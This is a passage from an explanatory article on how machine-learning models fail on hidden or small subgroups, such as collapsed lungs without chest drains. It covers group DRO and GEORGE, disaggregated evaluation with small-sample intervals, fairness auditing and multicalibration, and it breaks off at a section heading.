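A model can learn to use a shortcut cue even when the task is easy without it. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed this for simple classifiers and traced it to imbalances that the cue creates in the training data. The resulting gaps are often large. In *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), the worst-group accuracy of standard training ranges from 35.0% to 82.1% across nine datasets, and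 is 41.7% on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays.

### Hidden subclasses in medical images

Anyone who knows about the backgrounds in Waterbirds can measure the error rate for each combination of bird and background. Often the labels are too coarse for that. A "lung cancer" label, for example, covers tumours that differ in density and position. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, gave the name "hidden stratification" to the problems this causes. A hidden subclass is a distinct kind of case inside a labelled class that has no label of its own. They compared three ways of looking for such subclasses:

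| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Schema completion | Experts list the subclasses in advance and label the test cases | It misses any subclass the experts did not think of |
| Error auditing | An expert looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern | It depends on what the expert notices, and rare subclasses are easy to overlook |
| Algorithmic measurement | Software groups similar cases, and a person examines the groups with high error rates | It works only if the model represents the subclasses differently |

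The researchers first tried schema completion on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photos in 20 broad classes, each containing five narrower ones. They trained a model on the broad labels alone, then checked its accuracy on the narrower classes. The accuracy of the worst narrower class could be more than 30 percentage points below that of its broad class. When they shuffled the narrower labels at random, the variance in accuracy between the narrower classes fell by 66% on average, so chance could not explain most of the differences.

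The researchers then damaged the training data for two of the narrower classes. The table shows how often the model still put photos from those classes in the right broad class.

| Narrower class | Original data | 75% of its training photos removed | Random errors in 25% of its labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 78% | 64% | 73% |
| Mountain | 90% | 71% | 73% |

Accuracy for the broad classes fell by only two to five points. Because the researchers changed nothing else, this is good evidence that rarity and wrong labels cause concentrated failures.

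The medical results come mostly from the first version of the study, by Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019). Two of the three results use AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| X-rays | Measure | Overall | Weak subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
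| Hip fractures | Share of fractures found | 98.1% | Subtle fractures: 90.0% |
| Abnormal bones and joints (MURA) | AUC | 0.91 | Degenerative joint disease: 0.76 |
| Collapsed lung (CXR14) | AUC | 0.87 | No chest drain: 0.77 |

The hip result is statistically significant, but the test included only 38 subtle fractures, so about four misses account for the gap. Subtle signs cause misses in other kinds of scan too. In breast screening, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found more misses when the sign was architectural distortion, a disturbance in the pattern of breast tissue. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age.

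The MURA result shows that a weak subclass doesn't have to be rare. Degenerative disease, the weak subclass here, accounted for 43% of the abnormal cases. Metal hardware, such as screws and plates, accounted for only 11%, yet the model's AUC on it was 0.98. Hardware is easy to see, while signs of degeneration can be faint. Also, only 60% of the degenerative cases were originally labelled abnormal, so the model had been trained to call many of them normal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this gap was unlikely to matter clinically, because degenerative disease is rarely an important or unexpected finding.

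### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

The gap for collapsed lungs matters much more. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a tube called a chest drain. An X-ray taken afterwards can show both the collapsed lung and the drain, but the drain is much easier to see.

CXR14 contains 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the cases missed by a model trained on this dataset and found that many were collapsed lungs without a drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set according to whether a drain was present. The model's AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. Of its collapsed-lung predictions, 90% were correct in the first group and 60% in the second.

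About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had a drain, so the overall AUC of 0.87 mostly describes patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. An untreated collapsed lung can be life-threatening. An emergency department that used the model to flag new patients would see few drains, so its results would be closer to the AUC of 0.77 for cases without drains.

The researchers also tried a simple clustering algorithm on the same data. Drains appeared in 17% of cases in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster, so a person comparing the two would have had a good chance of spotting the cause. The same method did not separate the subclasses in MURA.

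### When the best model on average is worse for most cases

A hospital might try to avoid these problems by choosing the model with the highest accuracy. Models that do better on data like their training data usually also do better in a new setting. Some researchers have taken this as evidence that shortcuts are rarely a problem in practice.

Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT says that the model that performs best on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data" (Jarvis, 2026, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*). She was describing *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, a paper she wrote with Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), which they presented at the NeurIPS conference.

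For each dataset, the researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models in one setting and tested them in another. An algorithm then searched the new data for the largest subset on which models with higher accuracy in the first setting tended to have lower accuracy. They required a correlation of about −0.3, on a scale from −1 to 1. The range of 6% to 75% is the size of that subset in different datasets:

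| Task | New data | Largest subset found |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |
| Identifying animals at a new camera site | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Detecting toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (about 50%) |
| Finding abnormalities in chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (about 75%) |

So the 75% does not mean that a model failed on three-quarters of patients. It doesn't even mean that the best model came last on them, because a correlation describes a tendency across many models. The following hypothetical example shows how a better model on average can be slightly worse for most people:

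| Patients at the new hospital | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of patients | 80% correct | 82% correct |
| The other 25% | 90% correct | 70% correct |
| Average | 82.5% | 79% |

The algorithm was designed to find reversals, but the reversal in each subset remained when the researchers checked it on models they had not used to select that subset. Randomly chosen subsets kept the usual positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the selected subsets were not just collections of hard cases. In the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 across all the new data and −0.60 in the subset of 55,000. Patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, were more common in that subset.

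The reversal did not appear in general-purpose vision-language models, which were not trained specifically for these tasks. Salaudeen and colleagues caution that this does not show that those models avoid shortcuts, since they may have already seen all of the public datasets, or none of them.

### Training for the worst group

If failure pockets arise because training minimises the average, a different objective should shrink them. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the average loss in whichever group has the highest:

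minimise over θ: the maximum over groups g of (average loss in group g)

This amounts to preparing for the worst possible mix of cases, in which every case comes from the group on which the model does worst. The algorithm increases the weight of high-loss groups at each step of training. It needs a group label for every training example, but not for new cases after training.

Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with standard training on Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CelebA, a set of celebrity photos in which the model has to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of CelebA's 162,770 training photos show blond men. Each cell gives the average accuracy, then the worst-group accuracy.

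| Dataset | Standard training | Group DRO, usual settings | Group DRO, training stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3%, 60.0% | 97.4%, 76.9% | 93.2%, 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8%, 41.1% | 94.7%, 41.1% | 91.8%, 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5%, 65.7% | 82.0%, 66.4% | 81.4%, 77.7% |

With the usual settings, group DRO barely helped on two of the datasets because the network could fit every training example, which left almost no loss to reduce even in the worst group. Stopping training early prevented this perfect fit. Group DRO then raised accuracy in the worst group by 12 to 47 percentage points compared with standard training, while average accuracy fell by one to four points.

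The CelebA result supports the diagnosis particularly well. Worst-group accuracy more than doubled with the same photos and the same kind of network, so the photos must have contained enough information to recognise hair colour in most of the cases that standard training got wrong.

### GEORGE: estimating the groups first

Group DRO can't be used directly on hidden subclasses, because nobody has labelled them. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, a method that estimates the groups first. It trains an ordinary model, clusters the examples in each class by how that model represents them, and then runs group DRO with the clusters as groups.

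A model that represented two subclasses identically would perform equally well on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the model represents them at least somewhat differently.

| Worst-group result | Standard training | GEORGE | Group DRO with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (accuracy) | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| CelebA (accuracy) | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| Handwritten digits with few 8s (accuracy) | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
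| Skin lesions that needed a biopsy (AUC) | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |

GEORGE reduced average accuracy on the first three datasets by 0.6 to 1.6 points. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3% when the researchers formed the clusters using a large image model trained on other data, so poor clusters had been lowering it. The same change did not help on the other datasets.

Even the true labels made no difference on the skin lesions. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish imbalance in the data, which group DRO can correct, from "inherent hardness", the error that even the best possible model would make on the worst subclass. The lesions may be inherently hard, since doctors had needed a biopsy to diagnose them.

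### Whether the gains have held up

Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that these methods can produce large gains. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports that, when models predicted people's incomes after a change in the population, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 8% with standard training and 56% with group DRO.

Methods that estimate the groups have also improved. Garg and colleagues list two newer methods that reach 88.0% and 92.5% in the worst group on Waterbirds, compared with 76.2% for GEORGE. Many of the figures in their comparison come from earlier papers. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports that a method using estimated groups averaged 72.6% in the worst group across five tabular datasets, slightly higher than group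 DRO using the true groups.

Changing the mix of training data is another option. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) found that this could improve results for the worst-performing group without an explicit trade-off against average accuracy. But the average in that study gives every group the same weight, so accuracy on the original mix of cases could still have fallen.

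The gains are less reliable when conditions change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the kinds of case within the minority group, such as the species of bird. Most methods lost worst-group accuracy, and one method's fell by about 34.7% on CelebA. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that many evaluations assume the developer knows all the relevant groups in the data used to choose a model's settings, which may not be true in practice.

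#### Choosing the wrong groups

A group with a high error rate may not be the right group to use in training. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex than the other. Balancing men and women in the training data did not help. Later research found that the model was using chest drains and heart monitor wires as shortcuts, and that these appeared at different rates in men's and women's X-rays. When researchers balanced the test data for these devices, the gap disappeared.

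Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets. A misleading cue agreed with the right answer in 95% of cases in one group and 80% in the other. Using those two groups to correct the training made overall performance worse than doing nothing in 10 of 16 experiments. This happened because, however much weight each group gets, the cue still agrees with the answer in at least 80% of the weighted data, so the model keeps relying on it.

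Using groups defined by the cue and the answer raised accuracy in the weaker of the two original groups from 70.5% to 77.9%, whereas using the original groups lowered it to 69.4%. A hospital that finds a gap between men and women should therefore look for the cause before it retrains the model.

### Which causes can be fixed

The causes call for different remedies, and more than one may apply to the same failure pocket.

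| Cause | What would help | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | More examples of that kind, or more weight on the existing ones | Dolphins in CIFAR-100 |
| A shortcut | Examples in which the cue and the right answer disagree | Collapsed lungs without drains |
| Wrong labels | Checking and correcting the labels | Degenerative joint disease |
| Poor input | A better sensor or a second measurement | Faces in webcam photos |
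| No usable difference in the input | Nothing, unless there is another source of information | Identical twins in ordinary photos |

More data helps with a shortcut only if it includes enough cases where the shortcut fails. If a hospital doubled its collection of X-rays from patients with chest drains, the drain would become an even more reliable cue.

A developer can test some of these explanations with little effort. If the error rate for one kind of case falls steadily as the model trains on a quarter, a half and then all of the available examples, more examples will probably help. If experts who see the same images disagree with the labels, the labels need checking. If the experts can't decide on a label, the images may not contain enough information, although software can sometimes detect patterns that people miss.

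Getting this wrong can make group DRO harmful. Suppose poor images keep one group's loss at 0.6 or above however the model is trained, while another group's loss could fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The objective depends only on the highest loss, so this improvement would not change it. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) describes a related failure on small datasets, in which a single hard group gets nearly all the weight, and adds a term to the objective to keep the weights more even.

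When the input lacks the necessary information, the operator can still choose how to handle those cases. A clinic could send patients with ambiguous skin lesions for a biopsy instead of relying on the software's classification. The model's accuracy on those images would stay the same, but fewer patients would receive a wrong diagnosis.

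## Measuring error in groups that can be named in advance

A tester who knows that old photos, side views and cheap cameras cause misses can report a separate miss rate for each of them. Researchers call this disaggregated evaluation: reporting error separately for each group or condition instead of as one figure. It has five steps:

1. Choose attributes that are known or suspected causes of failure, such as the camera, the time lapse, or the person's age and sex.
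2. Record those attributes for every test case, including the cases the system gets right.
3. Collect enough cases from each group, which usually means taking more from small groups than their share of the total.
4. Report each group's error rate with an interval that shows how uncertain it is.
5. Weight the groups by their expected shares in use to estimate the average there.

Measuring a group's error rate requires knowing which cases belong to the group. NIST has no miss rate for injured faces because nobody recorded which of its photos showed an injury.

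### What a small group can reveal

If a test draws 10,000 cases at random, a group that makes up 0.5% of the population will contribute about 50 of them. If the system gets all 50 right, its true failure rate in the group could still be about 6%.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients, because a surgeon who has never seen a complication may wrongly conclude that the risk is negligible. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug safety specialists use the rule in the same way, including for separate age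 and sex groups.

The table uses the exact formula, which matters for very small groups.

| Cases from the group | Upper limit on the failure rate if none fail | Chance of seeing no failures if the true rate is 10% | Chance of seeing no failures if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 59% | 95% |
| 50 | 6% | 0.5% | 61% |
| 300 | 1% | Almost zero | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost zero | Almost zero |

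In a random test of 10,000 cases, a group with a 0.05% share would contribute only about five. Even if the system failed for one in ten people in that group, the tester would see no failures 59% of the time. A group with a 0.5% share would contribute about 50 cases, which is enough to reveal a failure rate of 10% but not to show that the rate is below 1%. Showing that would take about 300 cases without a failure, and a random test would need about 60,000 cases to include that many from the group.

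### Choosing an interval

The usual 95% interval for an error rate e measured on n cases is e ± 1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n). When a system makes no errors, this interval has zero width, even though the true error rate may be above zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. In their simulations with 100 cases, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

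They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which covers the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For a group of 50 cases, the usual formula and the Wilson interval give:

| Errors in 50 cases | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 1 | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 10.5% |
| 5 | 1.7% to 18.3% | 4.3% to 21.4% |

The 7.1% in the first row is higher than the 6% from the rule of three because a two-sided interval allows for error in both directions.

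Both formulas assume that the cases are independent, which is often wrong when one person supplies several of them. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, examined this problem with 4,282 recordings of 105 people that researchers had used to test five commercial speech recognition systems. When they treated every recording as independent, they found strong evidence that particular combinations of race and gender had error rates that the separate effects of race and gender could not explain. When they used one average per speaker, that evidence disappeared, although the separate effects remained. For a test that includes repeated attempts by the same people, the number of people in a group is often a better guide to the precision of its estimated error rate than the number of attempts.

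### Oversampling and reweighting

A tester who can identify members of a small group in advance can include more of them in the test. In the earlier example, a badly placed camera accounts for 0.5% of searches and has a 10% miss rate, compared with 0.05% for the other cameras. A tester who can run 10,000 searches could take 1,000 from that camera and 9,000 from the others.

The interval for the camera's miss rate would then shrink from about ±8 percentage points to about ±2. The interval for all the other searches would widen by only about 5%, because their number would fall from 9,950 to 9,000.

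However, the test would contain about 105 misses, a raw average of 1.05%, when the true average is 0.1%. To correct this, the tester weights each group's error rate by the group's share of real searches, or by its expected share if the mix is likely to change.

Oversampling also makes the overall average more precise in this example, because half of all the misses come from the small group. The standard error, which measures the random variation in an estimate, falls from about 0.032 to 0.024 percentage points.

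Reweighting works only if the tester knows how likely each case was to enter the sample. In a deployed AI system, people often review the cases that drew a complaint or an automatic flag, and nobody knows those probabilities. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, showed the resulting bias using conversations in which users had rated every response from a language model. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. Larger samples narrowed the intervals without reducing the bias, so fewer intervals contained the true rating.

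### When groups have different kinds of cases

Two groups can have different error rates because their cases differ in some other way. Suppose a face search system misses 1% of people with a recent enrolled photo and 5% of people with an old one, whichever group they belong to. In group A, 90% of the photos are recent, and in group B only 50% are.

| Group | Miss rate with its own photos | Miss rate if 70% of photos were recent |
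|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| B | 3.0% | 2.2% |

The first column correctly shows that the system fails group B more often. The second column, which gives both groups the same mix of photos, shows that the remedy is to replace old photos rather than retrain the software on more faces from group B.

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) recommend weighted comparisons like this alongside the ordinary ones. They point out that even the best possible model will usually perform differently in groups whose cases differ, so a gap does not prove that a better model exists. There can also be problems when the rates are equal. For example, if some patients never reach the hospital that supplied the data, both kinds of comparison may be invalid without assumptions about who is missing.

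### Combinations of attributes

Some high error rates appear only when several attributes occur together, like the high miss rates among people enrolled as teenagers and searched for ten years later. But checking combinations of attributes quickly leaves few cases in each group. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, so a test with 10,000 cases has fewer than ten per group on average, and many groups will be empty.

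Even three attributes can be too many. Herlihy and colleagues drew a test set of 5,000 hospital admissions of people with diabetes:

| Group | Cases |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 5,000 |
| Women | 2,689 |
| Women over 80 | 620 |
| Hispanic women over 80 | 6 |

Combining sex, four age bands and four categories of race or ethnicity produced 32 groups. Eight of them had fewer than ten cases, and nearly half had fewer than 25. Testers often leave out such small groups or merge them into "other", which can hide failures concentrated in one group, just as the overall average can.

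### Borrowing information from other groups

Another option is to combine a small group's own results with those of similar groups. Statisticians call this borrowing strength. A common version is a weighted average:

estimate = w × the group's own rate + (1 − w) × the rate predicted from other groups

The weight w is V/(V + d), where V is how much true rates vary between groups and d is how much the group's own rate would vary from sample to sample. Small groups have a large d, so their estimates depend mostly on the prediction.

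Suppose the other groups predict a failure rate of 4%, and true rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of three percentage points. Three groups each have an observed failure rate of 10%:

| Cases | Failures | Weight on the group's own rate | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9% | 4.5% |
| 50 | 5 | 33% | 6.0% |
| 900 | 90 | 90% | 9.4% |

One failure in ten cases could easily be bad luck, so an estimate of 4.5% is reasonable. But if the small group really does have a 10% failure rate, this method will hide most of the problem. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) describes this risk in educational testing, where some groups averaged about two students per state. A standard model pulled the results for very small groups towards the common average and gave intervals that were too narrow. The proposed alternative borrows less information when groups may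 differ, which makes its estimates somewhat less precise.

#### Structured regression

Herlihy and colleagues use a regression to decide which groups should inform each other. Their model predicts each group's rate from its race, age band and sex, from averages such as the number of recent hospital visits, and from an adjustment for that exact combination of attributes. It chooses the coefficients θ to minimise:

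sum over groups of (predicted rate − observed rate)² / variance of the observed rate + λ × sum of |θ|

Dividing by the variance gives more weight to precise results. The last term penalises large coefficients, so the model adjusts for a group only when the data support it. If λ is zero, every group keeps its own observed rate, and if λ is very large, every group gets the same estimate. The researchers choose λ by checking which value gives the best predictions for results left out of the fitting.

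They tested this by repeatedly drawing 5,000 cases from 73,988 hospital admissions and comparing the estimates with the rates in the full set. Their method was much more accurate than using each group's own rate, especially for groups with 25 cases or fewer. Its 95% intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Two older methods of pooling information across groups gave similarly accurate estimates but had no standard way of calculating intervals.

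With this method, Herlihy and colleagues detected no difference between groups in the share of high-risk patients that the model missed, but the intervals were very wide. They concluded that the sample was too small to show whether the model worked equally well for everyone.

#### Adding predictions for ungraded cases

Kawano and colleagues also use predicted grades. Suppose people have graded only a tenth of a system's answers, but another program can predict the grade of every answer. The tester averages the predictions in each group, then corrects that average using the gap between predicted and actual grades in the graded sample. The researchers adjust how much the predictions count and then combine the results across groups.

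They tested this on 9,324 benchmark questions of 34 types, estimating the accuracy of Microsoft's language model phi-4 from only about 27 graded answers per type. Estimating each type's accuracy from its own answers alone gave a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. Their best method reduced this to 5.9 points by using the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly. Pulling the estimates towards a common average without extra information barely helped.

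In the rated conversations, the groups were 63 combinations of language model and conversation type. For the quarter of groups with the least precise results, the method narrowed the average interval from 15 points to 7 on a 100-point scale. Good extra information can therefore substitute for some of the missing cases, but an evaluator still needs a properly drawn sample to check that information.

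### Small groups in NIST's iris test

Even very large tests can have too few cases to measure error in some groups. NIST publishes report cards for software that identifies people by the iris, the coloured ring around the pupil. One, updated in May 2026, covers an algorithm that missed 0.51% of enrolled people in a gallery of 500,000, using both eyes and a threshold that allowed one false alarm in 100 searches.

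The report card gives miss rates with 95% intervals by race, sex and eye colour, but NIST left out people recorded as neither male nor female, and people of races other than black and white, because the samples were too small. It also merged grey, blue and green eyes into "light", and brown and black eyes into "dark".

Among the remaining groups, white men make up 68.5% of the test data and black women 1.9%. If the 311,452 searches in NIST's statistical analysis have the same mix, about 5,900 were for black women. At the average miss rate, the system would miss about 30 of them. The 95% confidence interval for their miss rate would be roughly ±0.18 percentage points, compared with ±0.03 for white men.

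NIST also used a logistic regression, a model that predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. With p as the probability of a miss, the model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ sex + β₂ race + β₃ eye colour + β₄ (sex and eye colour) + β₅ (sex and race)

The last two terms let the effect of sex vary with eye colour and with race. There is no term for race and eye colour together, because the data included too few black people with light eyes. Under the model, light eyes therefore change the odds of a miss equally for black and white people of the same sex, so it could not reveal any additional effect of being black and having light eyes. NIST used statistical estimates for people whose eye colour was not recorded.

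The regression explained almost none of the variation in misses. Its score was 0.0000438 on a scale from 0 to 1, no more than would be expected by chance. This is good evidence against large differences in misses between the main groups for this algorithm, but it does not cover the groups that NIST left out.

### False discoveries

The more groups a tester checks, the more of them will look bad by chance. If all 1,024 cells had the same true error rate and enough cases for a valid test, about 51 would fail a test at the 5% significance level.

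The worst group's measured failure rate is especially misleading. If a system has a true failure rate of 10% in each of 1,000 groups, and the tester has 50 cases from each, the worst group will typically have about 13 failures, or 26%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, used in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), limits the share of false alarms among the groups a tester flags. The tester calculates a p-value for each group, which is the chance of a result at least as bad if the group has no real problem, and ranks the m groups from the lowest p-value to the highest. The p-value in position k is compared with a threshold of k/m × α, where α is the acceptable share of false alarms. The tester flags the last group whose p-value is at or below its threshold, along with every group ranked before it.

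With ten groups and an α of 10%, the five lowest p-values might be:

| Position | p-value | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Flag |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | Flag |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.03 | Flag |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.04 | Flag |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.05 | Do not flag |

A stricter correction, designed to avoid even one false flag, would use a limit of 0.01 for every group and flag only the first two.

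Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, distinguish flagging a group from certifying that the system works adequately for it. They accept a limited share of false flags because a false flag usually leads only to further investigation. False certification is more harmful, so they require all certified limits to hold at once with, for example, 95% probability. They calculate these limits by repeatedly resampling the test data and recording the largest deviation across all groups, after adjusting for group size.

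One audit of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, used data on 6,781 people to check 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. It flagged groups in which the tool wrongly labelled people high-risk at a rate more than five percentage points above average, and limited the expected share of flags that were false to 10%. The five-point margin prevents an audit with a very large dataset from flagging differences too small to matter. The margin also means that an auditor has to weigh false flags against missed problems, and *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) compares methods on both.

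### Systems that look fair on every single attribute

A tester might hope to avoid combinations by checking race and sex separately. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, show why this can fail. The following table adapts their example to error rates, with equal numbers of people in the four inner cells:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10% | 0% | 5% |
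| White | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Both | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A model can have a 5% error rate for men, women, black people and white people even when all its errors fall on black men and white women. Kearns and colleagues found similar but less extreme problems when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later experiments in which common methods for equalising results across single attributes often left large differences between combinations of attributes.

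Kearns and colleagues therefore propose checking every group in a large, overlapping collection. They consider a system acceptable if, for every group:

group's share × difference between its rate and the average ≤ γ

The auditor chooses the limit γ. Multiplying by the share makes the quantity possible to estimate, but it also gives small groups less weight. The bad camera in the earlier example has a share of 0.5% and a miss rate 9.9 percentage points above average, which gives 0.0005. A group containing half of all users would get the same score if its miss rate were only 0.1 percentage points above average. An auditor concerned mainly with failures in small groups would need a very low γ and a very large test.

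#### Why the worst group is hard to find

Ten yes-or-no attributes can define 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible groups, because each attribute can be required to be present, required to be absent, or ignored. A computer can check them all. The number of groups rises to about 387 million with 18 attributes and about 12 billion billion with 40.

Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient algorithm for searching the groups can be guaranteed to succeed in every case, although a clever one might avoid checking them all. They showed that the search is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, a machine learning problem known to be hard. The problem is to find a simple rule that predicts a label slightly better than chance, when there may be no simple rule that predicts it perfectly.

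Among people who should get a negative result, every positive result is a false positive. If these errors are more common in some group, membership of that group helps to predict them. Conversely, a rule that predicts the errors picks out a group in which they are more common. An auditor can therefore search for groups with higher error rates by training a model to predict the system's errors from the recorded attributes.

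The proof concerns the worst case, but ordinary learning methods often work well on real data. Kearns and colleagues used simple regressions to search for groups defined by 18 attributes in a dataset on communities and crime. They alternated between this search and retraining the classifier until it had similar false positive rates across those groups and was still accurate enough to be useful. But a weak group may exist even if such a search doesn't find one.

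The data needed grows much more slowly than the number of groups. For the quantity that Kearns and colleagues measure, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes. But how precisely a test can estimate the error rate inside a tiny group still depends on how many of the group's members are in the test.

### What multicalibration guarantees

A system that gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers is calibrated if events it gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. A system can be calibrated on average but not for particular groups. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of a complication. If the true risk is 30% for 500 of them and 10% for the other 500, the model is calibrated overall but understates the risk for the first group.

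In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues define a stronger standard called multicalibration. A multicalibrated model is approximately calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, including groups that overlap. Each group must be large enough, and a computer must be able to determine from the available data who belongs to it.

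Their algorithm looks for a group and a predicted value for which the predictions are wrong on average, adjusts those predictions, and repeats until it finds no more large errors. In the example, it would change the predictions to 30% and 10%. The procedure can correct an existing model without making it less accurate, as measured by the squared distance from the true probabilities. Finding the groups can be as hard as the search that Kearns and colleagues describe, and small groups require much more data.

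Multicalibration does not guarantee equal error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with rain forecasts for two cities. The forecast for city A is an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight. The forecast for city B is 20%, and it rains on two. Both forecasts are calibrated. But if people treat any chance above 50% as a prediction of rain, the forecast is wrong on every dry day in city A and on no dry day in city B.

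A multicalibrated model can also be very uncertain about everyone in a group. For example, it might give every patient a 50% risk because their scans are too blurred to tell them apart.

### Can an auditor always find a bad group?

Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor who looks hard enough will always find a group with a high error rate if any set of people counts as a group. The people a system got wrong form a group with a 100% error rate, so no imperfect system could pass a test that included that group.

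The objection does not apply to groups that an auditor can describe without knowing the results. An auditor can specify "women over 80 whose photos are more than ten years old" in advance, but can pick out "these 43 people" only after seeing who was misclassified. Similarly, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that a developer can be expected to make accurate predictions for groups that were identifiable from the data in advance, but not for people who later turned out to be lucky.

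Even when the search is limited to simple descriptions, some groups will look bad by chance, so the auditor should test any suspicious group again on new cases. In the earlier example, the worst of 1,000 identical groups had a failure rate of about 26%. On 50 new cases, that group would have about five failures, or 10%, while a real failure pocket would probably still have a high rate. If new cases are unavailable, the auditor can search half of the data and check the findings on the other half.

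Medical researchers face the same problem when they ask whether a drug works better for some patients than others. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) describes analyses of roughly 10 to 30 groups that researchers name before the trial. It warns that people tend to read too much into the most extreme results and recommends borrowing information across groups to reduce this.

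### Sensitive or missing group data

The other common objection is that testers often cannot get the data they need. People may not want to disclose their race or health, and records of either can put them at risk. Herlihy and colleagues note that categories such as race and gender are contested and that guessing them for other people is particularly fraught.

This is a serious obstacle only for some attributes. The camera, the time between photos and the angle of the head account for many of the misses in face recognition, and they reveal much less about a person than race or health does. For sensitive attributes, a developer may be able to test on a few thousand volunteers who provide the information instead of collecting it from every user, although volunteers can differ from other users.

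Testers sometimes use a proxy for group membership, as NIST did when it used country of birth in place of race. Errors in a proxy usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the failure rate is 10% in a group and 1% outside it, and only 70% of the people the proxy places in the group belong there. The group's measured failure rate will be 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 1%, or 7.3%. This assumes that mistakes in the proxy are unrelated to failures. If software guesses skin tone from the same dark photos that cause failures, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

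Even complete records can lack the attribute that identifies a group in which a model fails. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) examined a large set of chest X-rays with 20 recorded attributes, including patients' age, sex and other conditions. None of these attributes revealed a group in which the model's accuracy was very low. But software that grouped the images by their visual features and the model's predictions consistently found groups in which the model was right less than 60% of the time, compared with about 90% in most of the others.

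## Finding weak groups that nobody has named

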